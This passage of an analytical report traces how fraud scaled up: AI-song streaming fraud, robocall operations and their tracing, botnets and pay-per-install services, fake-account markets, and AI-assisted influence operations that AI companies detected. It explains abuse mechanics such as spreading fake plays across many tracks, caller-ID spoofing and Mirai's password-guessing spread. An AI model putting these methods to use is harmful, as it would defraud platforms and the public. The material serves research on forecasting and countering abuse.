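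Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, took advantage of this system from 2017. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), describes how he bought email accounts in bulk, used them to open streaming accounts, and paid people abroad to type in the details. A financial company supplied debit cards in false names. Rented cloud computers then played his songs around the clock. In October 2017 he calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, would make 661,440 plays a day and earn about $1.2 million a year. On those figures, each account would earn about $95 a month, several times the price of a subscription.

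He needed more songs. Hundreds of thousands of daily plays of a few tracks would have alerted the streaming services, but spread over 10,000 tracks they come to only 66 each. "We need to get a TON of songs fast," he wrote in December 2018, to get round the services' anti-fraud policies. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material.

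Smith solved the problem with AI. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, which agreed in a February 2019 contract to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. By June 2019 Smith reported income of $110,000 a month. At that level, 10,000 songs would have cost him $1.65 each, about a tenth of what Demand Media paid for an article. His supplier jokingly called the songs "instant music". They did not have to attract listeners, and Smith gave them random names such as "Zygotic Washstands".

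Companies saw signs of the fraud early. A distributor, which delivers musicians' songs to the streaming services, warned Smith about one song in March 2018, and that October it told him it would remove his releases. He began streaming AI songs the same month. In March 2019, when he was working with another distributor, a streaming service accused him of fraud. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects royalties for songwriters, stopped paying him in spring 2023. In February 2024 he was still boasting of four billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019. The streaming services, distributors and royalty collectors each had part of the evidence, but the public learned of the fraud only when prosecutors charged him later that year.

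Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). In October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in what the US Department of Justice called its first criminal case of AI-assisted streaming fraud (*North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

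Fake streaming began without AI. A Danish court gave a man the same sentence in March 2024 for using bots to inflate plays of 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Smith's case differs in the number of tracks, which ran to hundreds of thousands.

### Uploads and listening on Deezer

Since January 2025, the Paris-based streaming service Deezer has used software to detect fully AI-generated songs. Its figures are the best public record of how fast the number of these songs has grown.

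| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Other uploads per day (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | – |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

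The starting figure comes from The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026), and the January 2026 figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. The others come from company announcements: Deezer (2025), Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two. It suggests that AI songs added to other music from November 2025 to April 2026 rather than replacing it.

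Deezer puts its detector's accuracy at 99.8% and expects it to flag fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks by mistake. But its researchers have acknowledged that the software recognises only songs from certain generators, so uploaders can evade it, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Deezer also sells the software to other companies, which gives it a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, as Brightmail had with spam. It tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and had detected 42 million by August 2026, which would mean about 118,000 a day in 2026, more than any daily figure it has published. The total may include older songs that Deezer found when it searched its existing catalogue.

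AI tracks made up 1–3% of Deezer's streams in April 2026 and the same share in October. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If the 85% figure is right, real people playing AI songs accounted for less than 0.5% of all streams.

Deezer attributes the low listening to its policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, which must be part of the reason. Other services have been more permissive, and some acts that appear to be AI have large audiences there. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* pointed to Blow Records, which had 1.7 million monthly listeners on Spotify, though an outsider cannot tell how many of them are bots. Poor quality is a weaker explanation, because 97% of 9,000 people in a survey that Deezer commissioned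 could not tell AI songs from a human-made one.

Cost explains more of the gap between uploads and listening, because listening time is limited but a song that costs almost nothing to make is worth uploading even if hardly anyone plays it. Deezer decided in July 2026 to delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. Fraud widens the gap further, because someone like Smith needs a large catalogue to keep the number of plays per song low. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public that his team had first wondered whether the AI songs were a new genre or reflected a change in young people's taste. They found no sign of either, and he described much of the material as essentially spam.

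Uploads are therefore a better early sign than listening figures, which alone would have suggested that little was happening. But uploads are weaker evidence than they seem, because they reflect how cheap songs have become to make and include the work of hobbyists as well as fraudsters. The same daily count could also come from fifty uploaders or fifty thousand. Better evidence of an industry comes from the fraudulent streams, the suppliers Smith used for accounts, cards and songs, and his ability to carry on after distributors caught him.

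Even so, AI songs were probably a minority of the fraud. If they had 1–3% of Deezer's streams in 2025 and 85% of those were fake, they accounted for between a tenth and a third of the service's fraudulent streams. AI seems to have made an existing fraud harder to detect and its songs cheaper to produce. A forecaster watching only AI uploads would have missed most of the fraud.

### Dated signals

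Outsiders began to measure Demand Media's output only after it had reached thousands of items a day, so few of the signals for cheap articles came before their rise. The rise of AI songs began in early 2025.

Articles:

- Third quarter of 2008, before or early in the rise: Demand Media buys articles by the piece and projects a return on them. The figures became public only in its 2010 share filing.
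- August to December 2009, during: technology writers complain about search results.
- July 2010 to January 2011, during: start-ups, then Yahoo and AOL, copy the model.
- January 2011, during: the stock market values Demand Media at over $2 billion, a month before Panda. This signal misled.
- October 2011, after: Demand Media cuts eHow assignments.

AI songs:

- March to October 2018, before: a distributor flags Smith's streams, and he tests AI songs. Only the companies involved could see this.
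- February 2019, before: an AI company contracts to supply up to 10,000 songs a month. This became public in 2024.
- Spring 2023, before: the Mechanical Licensing Collective stops paying Smith.
- 2024, before: a Danish court jails a streaming fraudster, and US prosecutors charge Smith.
- Early 2025 to June 2026, during: AI uploads to Deezer rise from 10,000 to 90,000 a day.
- 2025, during: up to 85% of streams of AI tracks on Deezer are fraudulent.
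- April to October 2026, during: listening stays at 1–3% of streams. This signal misled.

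## Robocalls

A robocall is a phone call that uses an automatic dialler or a recorded or artificial voice. Many are lawful and useful, such as school closure notices. Illegal robocalls work like spam, except that most spammers sent buyers to a website, while a robocaller usually passes them to a person, whose time is expensive.

### Why calling became cheap

*Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) reports that deregulation in the 1990s lowered the price of phone calls in the United States and that telemarketing rose sharply. Most telemarketers at the time sold legitimate goods. Deregulation also left the network divided among more than 1,000 phone companies, or carriers. Most carriers now use internet telephony, which sends voice as ordinary data. A small carrier with few customers has a reason to accept bulk traffic that a larger one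 might refuse.

Callers no longer need their own equipment, because they can rent an automatic dialler online, upload a recording and a list of numbers, and leave it to run. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI coding assistants let people who cannot program use these services, and that unanswered calls cost the caller nothing.

Caller-ID spoofing, or displaying a false number, is possible because the systems that connect calls have no built-in check on the caller's number. Their designers assumed only trusted companies would use them. From June 2025 to February 2026, Altwlkany and colleagues ran a honeypot, a set of unused phone numbers that records who calls them. About 90% of the calls displayed a number from the same country as the number they reached, which makes people more likely to answer.

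Invented figures can illustrate the effect on the break-even formula. Suppose a carrier charges one cent a minute for answered calls, and people answer one call in five and hang up after six seconds. Five billion calls would then cost $1 million. If each sale earned the caller $500, one sale in every 2.5 million calls would cover the bill.

### The path of a car-warranty call

Five billion calls is the scale of a real operation, the largest that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, had ever investigated. It offered car owners what sounded like an extension of the manufacturer's warranty. They were really being sold service contracts. One of its calls went through these steps:

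1. A company that sells service contracts hired the operation to find buyers. Three of the operation's companies had agreements of this kind, according to Manatt's *FCC Reaches New Heights With $300M Robocall Fine*.
2. The operation supplied a recorded script, chose a caller ID to display and started the dialler, at its own expense.
3. A carrier accepted the call for a fee and passed it on. Each carrier along the route charged the one before it, until the call reached the recipient's phone company.
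4. The recording told the recipient to press 1 for a "warranty specialist". Anyone who did so eventually reached the client's sales agent, as In Compliance's *FCC Proposes Record $300 Million Fine for Illegal Robocalls* describes.
5. The agent sold the contract, and the buyer's money paid for all the earlier steps.

The operation was therefore a lead seller, a business that finds likely customers and sells them to others. Thomas and colleagues would call it a support centre for the contract sellers. Because the recording screened the people called, nobody had to pay staff to talk to the vast majority who hung up.

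According to the FCC (2023), the operation made more than five billion calls to more than 500 million numbers in three months of 2021. That is about 640 calls a second. It displayed more than a million caller IDs, according to Engadget's *FCC issues record $300 million fine for auto warranty robocallers*.

The two men behind it, Roy Cox and Aaron Michael Jones, had been under lifetime telemarketing bans since 2013 and 2017. Fierce Network's *FCC fines auto warranty robocallers nearly $300 million* reports that the bans followed lawsuits by the FTC and the State of Texas. The operation had run since at least July 2018, after both bans, so it meets the test of resuming after enforcement.

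### How investigators trace a call

Each carrier knows only which company handed it a call. To find the source, investigators start with the recipient's phone company and ask each carrier in turn where the call came from. The Industry Traceback Group, a clearinghouse for these requests, handles more than 300 a month, and the FCC requires carriers to answer within 24 hours.

In July 2022 the FCC named eight carriers that tracebacks had linked to the warranty calls. Fierce Network lists two of them, Geist Telecom and Mobi Telecom, among the operation's own trading names. The FCC then ordered every US carrier to stop carrying the traffic. Warranty calls fell by 99%, according to the call-blocking company RoboKiller, cited in Engadget's *Robocall company may receive the largest FCC fine ever*.

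The FCC issued the $299,997,000 fine in August 2023, more than a year after the order that stopped the calls. It comes to about six cents a call, which would be a severe penalty if the operators paid it. But the FCC had still not collected its previous record fine, $225 million for another robocall scam, according to EPIC's *FCC Proposes $300 Million Fine for Car Warranties Robocall Scam* (2023).

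A wider FTC crackdown, Project Point of No Entry, also targeted carriers that let illegal calls into the country. Prasad and colleagues compared the recordings behind its 31 enforcement actions with calls to their own honeypots, and estimated that about 99% of the campaigns stopped. This probably overstates the effect. They defined a campaign as a set of calls with nearly identical audio, so a caller who recorded a new message would count as having stopped. Many campaigns are also short-lived anyway. More than half of the callback numbers in one honeypot's recordings appeared for less than a day.

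Enforcement was slow as well. When the honeypot detected a campaign before investigators did, it was 387 days ahead on average. The surviving campaigns had spread their calls over several carriers. One, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten.

### The volume record

Robocalls increased rapidly in the United States around 2010. The FTC told the Senate in 2013 that it had received about 63,000 robocall complaints a month in late 2009 and more than 200,000 a month by late 2012. Complaints peaked in the 2017 fiscal year, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026).

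The table compares later complaints with estimates from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app. The complaint figures come from the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), and the YouMail figures come from Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

| Year | FTC complaints, all unwanted calls | FTC complaints, robocalls | YouMail estimate of all robocalls |
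|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million | 50–55 billion |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million | 50–55 billion |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million | 50–55 billion |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million | 52.8 billion |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million | 52.5 billion |

Complaints to the FTC more than halved while YouMail's estimate of calls hardly changed. The FTC's years end in September and YouMail's in December, but that cannot explain the difference. YouMail extrapolates its national estimate from calls to its own users, according to Enterprise Security Tech, and its total includes lawful reminders and alerts. Complaints depend on people's willingness to report calls, and someone whose phone labels a call "Scam Likely" may just ignore it.

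Prasad and colleagues' own honeypot showed a 25% to 50% decline from 2019 to 2024, which seems to support the complaint figures. But callers may learn to avoid honeypots. When Altwlkany and colleagues switched theirs from rejecting calls to answering them with a recorded warning, the number of calls sometimes fell tenfold.

YouMail's figures also make it unclear how much the warranty crackdown reduced robocalls. If its count is comparable with the FCC's, the operation made more than a third of all US robocalls in early 2021. Yet the annual total stayed above about 50 billion after carriers cut the operation off. Either other callers replaced the lost traffic or the two counts measure different things. Most of the drop in complaints came too early for the July 2022 order to have caused it.

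The trend turned upwards in fiscal year 2025, when robocall complaints rose by 46%. Altwlkany and colleagues cite the consumer group US PIRG's finding that scam and telemarketing calls rose by 15.6% over 2025, so unwanted calls increased even though YouMail's total did not.

YouMail estimates that US consumers received an average of under four billion robocalls a month in the six months to February 2026, and 4.25 billion in June, according to its *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). The July estimate of 4.35 billion was the highest in a year, though little changed from July 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that 49% of the July calls were telemarketing or suspected scams, and that one campaign offering "pre-approved" loans made more than 40 million calls.

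### What could be seen early

Falling call prices were the first sign, but they preceded the rise of robocalls by more than a decade. A forecaster who raised the alarm in the 1990s would have been right about telemarketing but wrong about robocalls for years. Nassar and colleagues gave a better-timed warning in 2007, when they wrote that attacks on internet telephony would soon do major harm (quoted in Altwlkany and colleagues). This was an expert judgement, without a measurement that others could track.

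Researchers measured the signs that now look most useful only after robocalls had increased. One is the silent call. In *Who's Calling?*, Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues (2020) recorded unsolicited calls to as many as 66,606 lines over 11 months, and in about 63% of the calls speech filled less than a tenth of the recording. Some silent calls probably test which numbers are in use, in preparation for later campaigns. Others may come from software that plays its message only when it detects a human voice. A rise in silent calls could therefore mean that more robocalls are coming, or only that callers have better equipment.

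Robocallers also change numbers rapidly, which is another sign and weakens any defence based on complaints. Prasad and colleagues calculated that a blocklist of every number reported to the FTC would have stopped at most 21% of the calls to one of their honeypots and 12% of those to the other. Honeypots generally recorded a number before consumers reported it.

### What call authentication changed

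The main technical remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, a system of digital signatures for calls. The carrier where a call begins signs it with one of three grades:

- A: the carrier knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number;
- B: it knows the customer but did not supply the number;
- C: it has no relationship with the caller.

The FCC set a deadline of 30 June 2021, with exceptions for smaller carriers.

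Robocallers adapted to call signing. In Prasad and colleagues' honeypot, carriers had signed about 60% of unsolicited calls in November 2021 and about 80% in May 2024. In 2024 about half of all the calls carried an A, the grade meant to indicate the most trust. Callers had increasingly moved from false numbers to real ones, which they could obtain in bulk and soon discard, so the growing share of signed calls was not a sign of progress against robocalls.

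The system still gives investigators a place to start, because a signature identifies the carrier that vouched for the call. But a signature does not show that the caller is honest, and it is lost if the call passes through older equipment that does not use the internet. Calls from abroad are another gap. By October 2025 robocalls were rising among calls with a B grade, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* by TransNexus, which sells the technology.

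If callers now depend on real numbers, restricting the supply of those numbers might limit robocalls. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that on 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers. The stated aims were to prevent scam robocalls and Chinese cyber-espionage.

### The imitation of President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general estimated that there were 5,000 to 25,000 calls, a number the warranty operation had made in 40 seconds or less.

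Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and later said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them on the network, had signed them with an A-level attestation.

On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the existing robocall law, so callers need the recipient's prior consent. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. A jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in 2025.

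By the three tests of industrialisation, this was an isolated incident. It was cheap per target, and separate suppliers provided the voice and the phone connection, but only because the robocall industry already existed. Kramer collected nothing from the people he called, so v in the formula was zero. The calls did not resume.

### Whether AI-voiced mass calling followed

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026. Altwlkany and colleagues say lifelike artificial voices are one reason robocalls have become easier to make, but they sorted their recordings by subject and did not count the synthetic voices. The subjects were familiar, such as government benefits, Google business listings and loans.

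Robocall volume shows no jump that AI voices would explain. YouMail's total was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024. The rise in scam and telemarketing calls might include AI-voiced campaigns, but the figures don't separate these from ordinary recordings.

There is also an economic reason to expect little change from AI voices alone. Playing a recording to one more person already costs nothing, so a synthetic voice saves only the small fixed cost of making it. The expensive part of a robocall scam is the person who talks to those who respond. A third of the US calls that Altwlkany and colleagues analysed gave a number to call back, and somebody or something has to answer it. An AI that could hold that conversation would cut costs far more than one that reads a script. (Cloned voices aimed at single victims, such as a relative's, are a different kind of fraud.)

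Prasad and colleagues found early signs of this. Some campaigns wait for the recipient to reply before they continue, and an interactive honeypot that talked back captured more from them than one that said only "Hello". The researchers expected generative AI to make such calls more common. But simple software can also wait for a sound and then play the next recording, so an interactive call does not necessarily use AI. Better evidence would be a growing share of automated callers that can answer an unexpected question.

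The clearest sign of demand comes from lawful politics. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices on mobile phones without consent. The consumer group NCLC objected that this would spread misinformation and "deepfakes" before the midterm elections (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (ABC News, 2026) described the request as under consideration, but *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (Token Runner, 2026) reported that the FCC told Reuters it had "zero plans" to act on it. The petition suggests that the 2024 ruling was still restraining callers who obey the law, though callers who already ignore bans and consent rules have less reason to care about it.

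### Dated signals

Taking 2010 as the start of the rise in robocalls, the signals fall as follows.

- 1990s, before: call prices fall after deregulation. This came too early to show when robocalls would grow.
- 2007, before: researchers predict serious harm from attacks on internet telephony.
- Late 2009 to late 2012, during: monthly robocall complaints to the FTC more than triple.
- July 2018 at the latest, during: the warranty operation starts finding buyers for contract sellers, despite its leaders' telemarketing bans.
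- 2020, during: researchers report that most calls to their honeypot are silent or nearly so.
- Early 2021, during: one operation displays more than a million caller IDs.
- November 2021 to May 2024, during: the share of unsolicited calls with a signature rises from 60% to 80%. This signal misled.
- July 2022, during: the FCC orders carriers to block warranty calls, which fall by 99%.
- October 2024 to September 2025, during: robocall complaints rise by 46%.

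For AI-voiced mass calling, no rise was visible by July 2026:

- January 2024: the imitation of President Biden reaches thousands of voters. As a sign that mass calling would follow, it has so far been a false alarm.
- August 2026: a political group seeks permission to use AI voices without consent.

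## Bot networks: infected computers and fake accounts

The word "bot" can mean an infected computer in a botnet or a fake social media account run by software. Spammers used infected computers to send email, and Michael Smith used fake accounts to play his songs. Traders began selling both kinds of bot ready-made, so the price of bots and the number for sale may give early warning of many kinds of abuse.

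### Installs by the thousand

To build a botnet, a criminal once had to write malicious software, get it onto other people's computers and find a way to make money from them. By 2010 a pay-per-install service would do the infecting for a fee. Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, describe how a sale worked:

1. A client paid the service to run a program on a chosen number of computers in chosen countries.
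2. The service gave its affiliates a small program called a downloader. Each affiliate's copy carried an identifying number.
3. The affiliates infected computers with the downloader, for example by hiding it in software on file-sharing networks.
4. The downloader fetched the client's program, ran it and reported the affiliate's number. The service then paid the affiliate a commission.

A thousand infected computers in the United States or Britain cost $100 to $180, while a thousand in the least popular countries, mostly in Asia, cost $7 or $8. An operator who lost a botnet of 10,000 computers could therefore replace it for between $70 and $1,800. Caballero and colleagues concluded that even if defenders cleaned every infected machine, a botnet's owner could resume business for a modest payment.

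To find out who was buying, the researchers wrote programs that imitated the downloaders of four services and collected the files the services sent out, without infecting anyone. They gathered more than a million files in the six months from August 2010. The first month's files included 12 of the 20 most common malware families that the security firm FireEye had seen that spring. Spam botnets, fake antivirus programs and data-stealing software all came through the same few services, so a fall in the price of installs would have made several kinds of abuse cheaper.

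Some affiliates bought installs from the same service they sold to. Caballero and colleagues suspect that these affiliates were exploiting price differences. A service could charge several clients for the same infected computer, so it might sell an install for less than it paid an affiliate for one.

This trade was already well established, so the study cannot show when it grew. One of the four services had used five brand names since about 2005. The researchers found the services partly through forums where the services advertised for affiliates. Those advertisements were public before the infections they led to, but nobody seems to have counted them over time.

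A more open version of the trade later outgrew the criminal one, so a forecaster who watched only malware would have missed the larger market. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) estimated that commercial pay-per-install networks caused more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Their clients paid $0.10 to $1.50 per install, mostly to spread programs that inserted ads or changed browser settings.

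### Attacks for hire and the release of Mirai's code

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Booter services sell these attacks by subscription, usually by the month, and the customer only has to name a target. Booters are much alike, according to *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018), which cites British police as saying that one young operator had made $385,000. Most customers seem to be private individuals attacking each other. Booters look for customers among strangers, so outsiders can also see their subscriptions and price lists.

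Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016, is a rare case in which a jump in the number of operators can be dated. It infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. Each infected device searched the internet for others and tried to log in with ten username and password pairs from a list of 62 common ones. When one worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. In September it hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest attacks recorded up to then.

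On 30 September 2016, Mirai's author published its source code on a public hacking forum, so anyone could set up a copy. Antonakakis and colleagues extracted the addresses of control servers from about 1,000 samples of the software and grouped the servers that shared infrastructure. By February 2017 they had found 33 separate groups and 48 different password lists. Some groups may have had the same owner, so 33 is only a rough count of operators. The competing versions came into operation after the release. The original botnet's servers were the busiest until early October, but newer groups overtook them in the middle of the month, so the release gave about two weeks' warning.

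The new operators did not need to be skilled. The group whose servers reached the highest daily peak showed no sign of having developed the code. Another group kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th of the 33.

The number of infected devices also rose. SecurityWeek reported that the telecoms company Level 3 saw it more than double after the release, to nearly 500,000. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that it peaked at 600,000 and was usually 200,000 to 300,000. Part of the growth came from versions that, unlike the original, exploited a flaw in home routers. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples, though one operator can produce many samples.

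Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 Mirai attacks on 5,046 targets over five months. Many of the targets were game servers, and others included a Russian cooking blog and an Italian politician's site. The researchers thought this odd mixture resembled the targets of booter customers. Mirai operators also attacked each other, and 47 of the 484 internet addresses that hosted their control servers were targets.

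An even earlier sign came on 1 August 2016, when computers began looking up one group's web addresses, 86 days before its first recorded attack. But nobody could have known which addresses to watch until researchers had reverse-engineered the software. At least 17% of Mirai's web addresses had also belonged to someone else before they expired, so some early lookups may have had nothing to do with the botnet.

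### How much of cybercrime criminals could buy

Pay-per-install services and booters made it seem that criminals would soon be able to buy every step of a crime. Van Wegberg and colleagues tested this using data from eight anonymous online marketplaces, from Silk Road to AlphaBay, covering 2011 to 2017. They reasoned that anonymous marketplaces should be a natural place to sell commodities, because buyers do not need to know or trust a particular seller.

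They broke the main criminal business models into 13 components. They then trained software on 1,500 hand-labelled listings and used it to sort about 44,000 listings by component. They used buyers' feedback as a minimum count of sales, which came to more than 564,000 transactions. Total revenue was at least $15 million, with just over $8 million from sales to other criminals and nearly $7 million from retail goods such as fake IDs and stolen streaming accounts.

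| Component sold to other criminals | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out (such as stolen card details and money laundering) | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites | 664 | $286,405 |
| Email (such as address lists) | 550 | $97,280 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets | 125 | $46,904 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 |

Cash-out made up 93% of the sales to other criminals. The researchers found no listings for three components, including customer support. Excluding cash-out, monthly revenue grew from about $5,000 in 2013 to $15,000 in 2017, which was still tiny. Van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that commoditisation was patchier than security companies had suggested. Ransomware reportedly made more than $1 billion in 2016, and they argued that such profits should have led to far more trade in components if newcomers could simply buy them.

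The main objection is that the trade may have happened elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that anonymous marketplaces are poorly suited to subscriptions, affiliate programmes and sellers who do not use English. That rules out much of the pay-per-install and booter business. The Cutwail spam botnet made an estimated $1.7 million or more in just over a year, at least 36 times what all the botnet listings earned in six years. Criminals who wanted something complicated probably also dealt with people they knew on private forums.

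Missed sales within the marketplaces matter less. The researchers estimated AlphaBay's total sales, including drugs, at $223 million, while US prosecutors put the deposits at $450 million. Even if the prosecutors were right, doubling the estimated botnet revenue would leave it below $100,000. A forecaster should therefore check several kinds of market before deciding that a component is unavailable, and look for sales as well as advertisements.

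### Merchants of fake accounts

Social networks try to prevent bulk registration with CAPTCHAs, email checks and limits on sign-ups from each internet address. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues investigated the merchants who get round these checks in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 fake accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013. The median price was four cents per account. Merchants filled 70% of the orders within a day, and their prices barely changed over the ten months.

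The researchers used the purchased accounts to learn how merchants registered them, then found several million more. In active months, the 27 merchants were responsible for 10–20% of all accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam. Yet they made only an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 from the sales, so a support service can matter a great deal to abusers without earning much.

With the researchers' help, Twitter then suspended 95% of these accounts. Advertised prices did not rise appreciably, but 90% of the accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already suspended when they arrived. At four cents per account, a working one now cost about 40 cents. A price index would miss this increase unless it accounted for quality.

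Phone verification had a more visible effect. Merchants asked about $0.10 for a Facebook account without it and $0.45 to $1.50 for one with it, although the researchers did not test whether the Facebook accounts were genuine.

### The Cambridge index, and why prices and stocks move early

Most large platforms now send a code by text message before they open an account. Vendors therefore run "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers that receive the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the team behind the index identified 17 vendors and selected the ten with the most web traffic.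 The team calculates the index from four of these at a time and keeps the others in reserve.

In the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Prices were high in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. The average was $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.89 for Telegram and $0.10 for X, so verifying 1,000 X accounts would cost about $100.

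Here too, paying the advertised price does not guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Physical SIM cards generally worked better than virtual numbers, which platforms can recognise more easily.

Prices and stocks of fake accounts can change before abuse begins, because abusers have to obtain accounts before using them. Thomas and colleagues found that merchants registered accounts months before selling them, since buyers valued older accounts, which attract less suspicion. A growing stock therefore means sellers expect demand. A rising price may mean either that buyers are preparing a campaign or that a platform has made accounts harder to create, in which case abuse might soon fall.

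The Cambridge team's analysis of eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between summer 2024 and summer 2025, helps to separate these explanations. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link with elections on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. A Facebook account from one country can post about another country's election without most readers noticing. Extra demand before a vote explains this pattern better than a general increase in the cost of SIM cards.

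The rise is small, though, and some of the demand could come from ordinary campaigners sending bulk messages. To use the rise as a warning sign, a forecaster would need to know how often prices rise by 12–15% when no election is near.

### AI-run personas

Fake accounts also need posts, which language models have made nearly free to produce. AI companies can sometimes detect an operation before social networks do, because its operator uses the companies' models to write the plans and invent the accounts' supposed owners.

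Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned one such account in June 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The operator was using Claude to build a surveillance platform aimed at social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Claude received about 25 posts at a time and estimated each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. The operator also had Claude write posts in four languages for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government.

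Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts, which it believed were being stocked for later use. It caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the operator had used the accounts against real people. Anthropic lists the account names as part of a synthetic training corpus, so some may have existed only as training data, which would be evidence of planning but not yet of a stock.

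A public sign had appeared three years earlier, in February 2023, when the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure it had found in leaked Colombian military files. S2T was offering fake accounts that could infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and prepare the way for phishing. Like the advertisements for spam software in 1998, the brochure showed what someone hoped to sell, but not that anyone was using it.

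Some companies already sell online influence campaigns. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the network's fake commenter accounts on X were created in June and July. On 11 September the sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anyone who had connected the registrations would have had roughly two months' warning. An Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia that let users set how many artificial views each politician's posts received.

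### Measured reach

The Breakout Scale, a common way to rate influence operations, runs from 1 (one community on one platform) to 6. It measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Anthropic both use it, so the two companies' cases can be compared.

| Operation | Reported by | Output or accounts | Breakout Scale |
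|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political marketer | Anthropic | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| LKM Company, France | Anthropic | 8,913 articles; more than 250 fake commenters | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey | Anthropic | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | Anthropic | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Rybar, a Russian network | OpenAI | Batches of comments for X and Telegram | High 3 |
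| Campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | Fake news pages, articles and comments | Low 4 |
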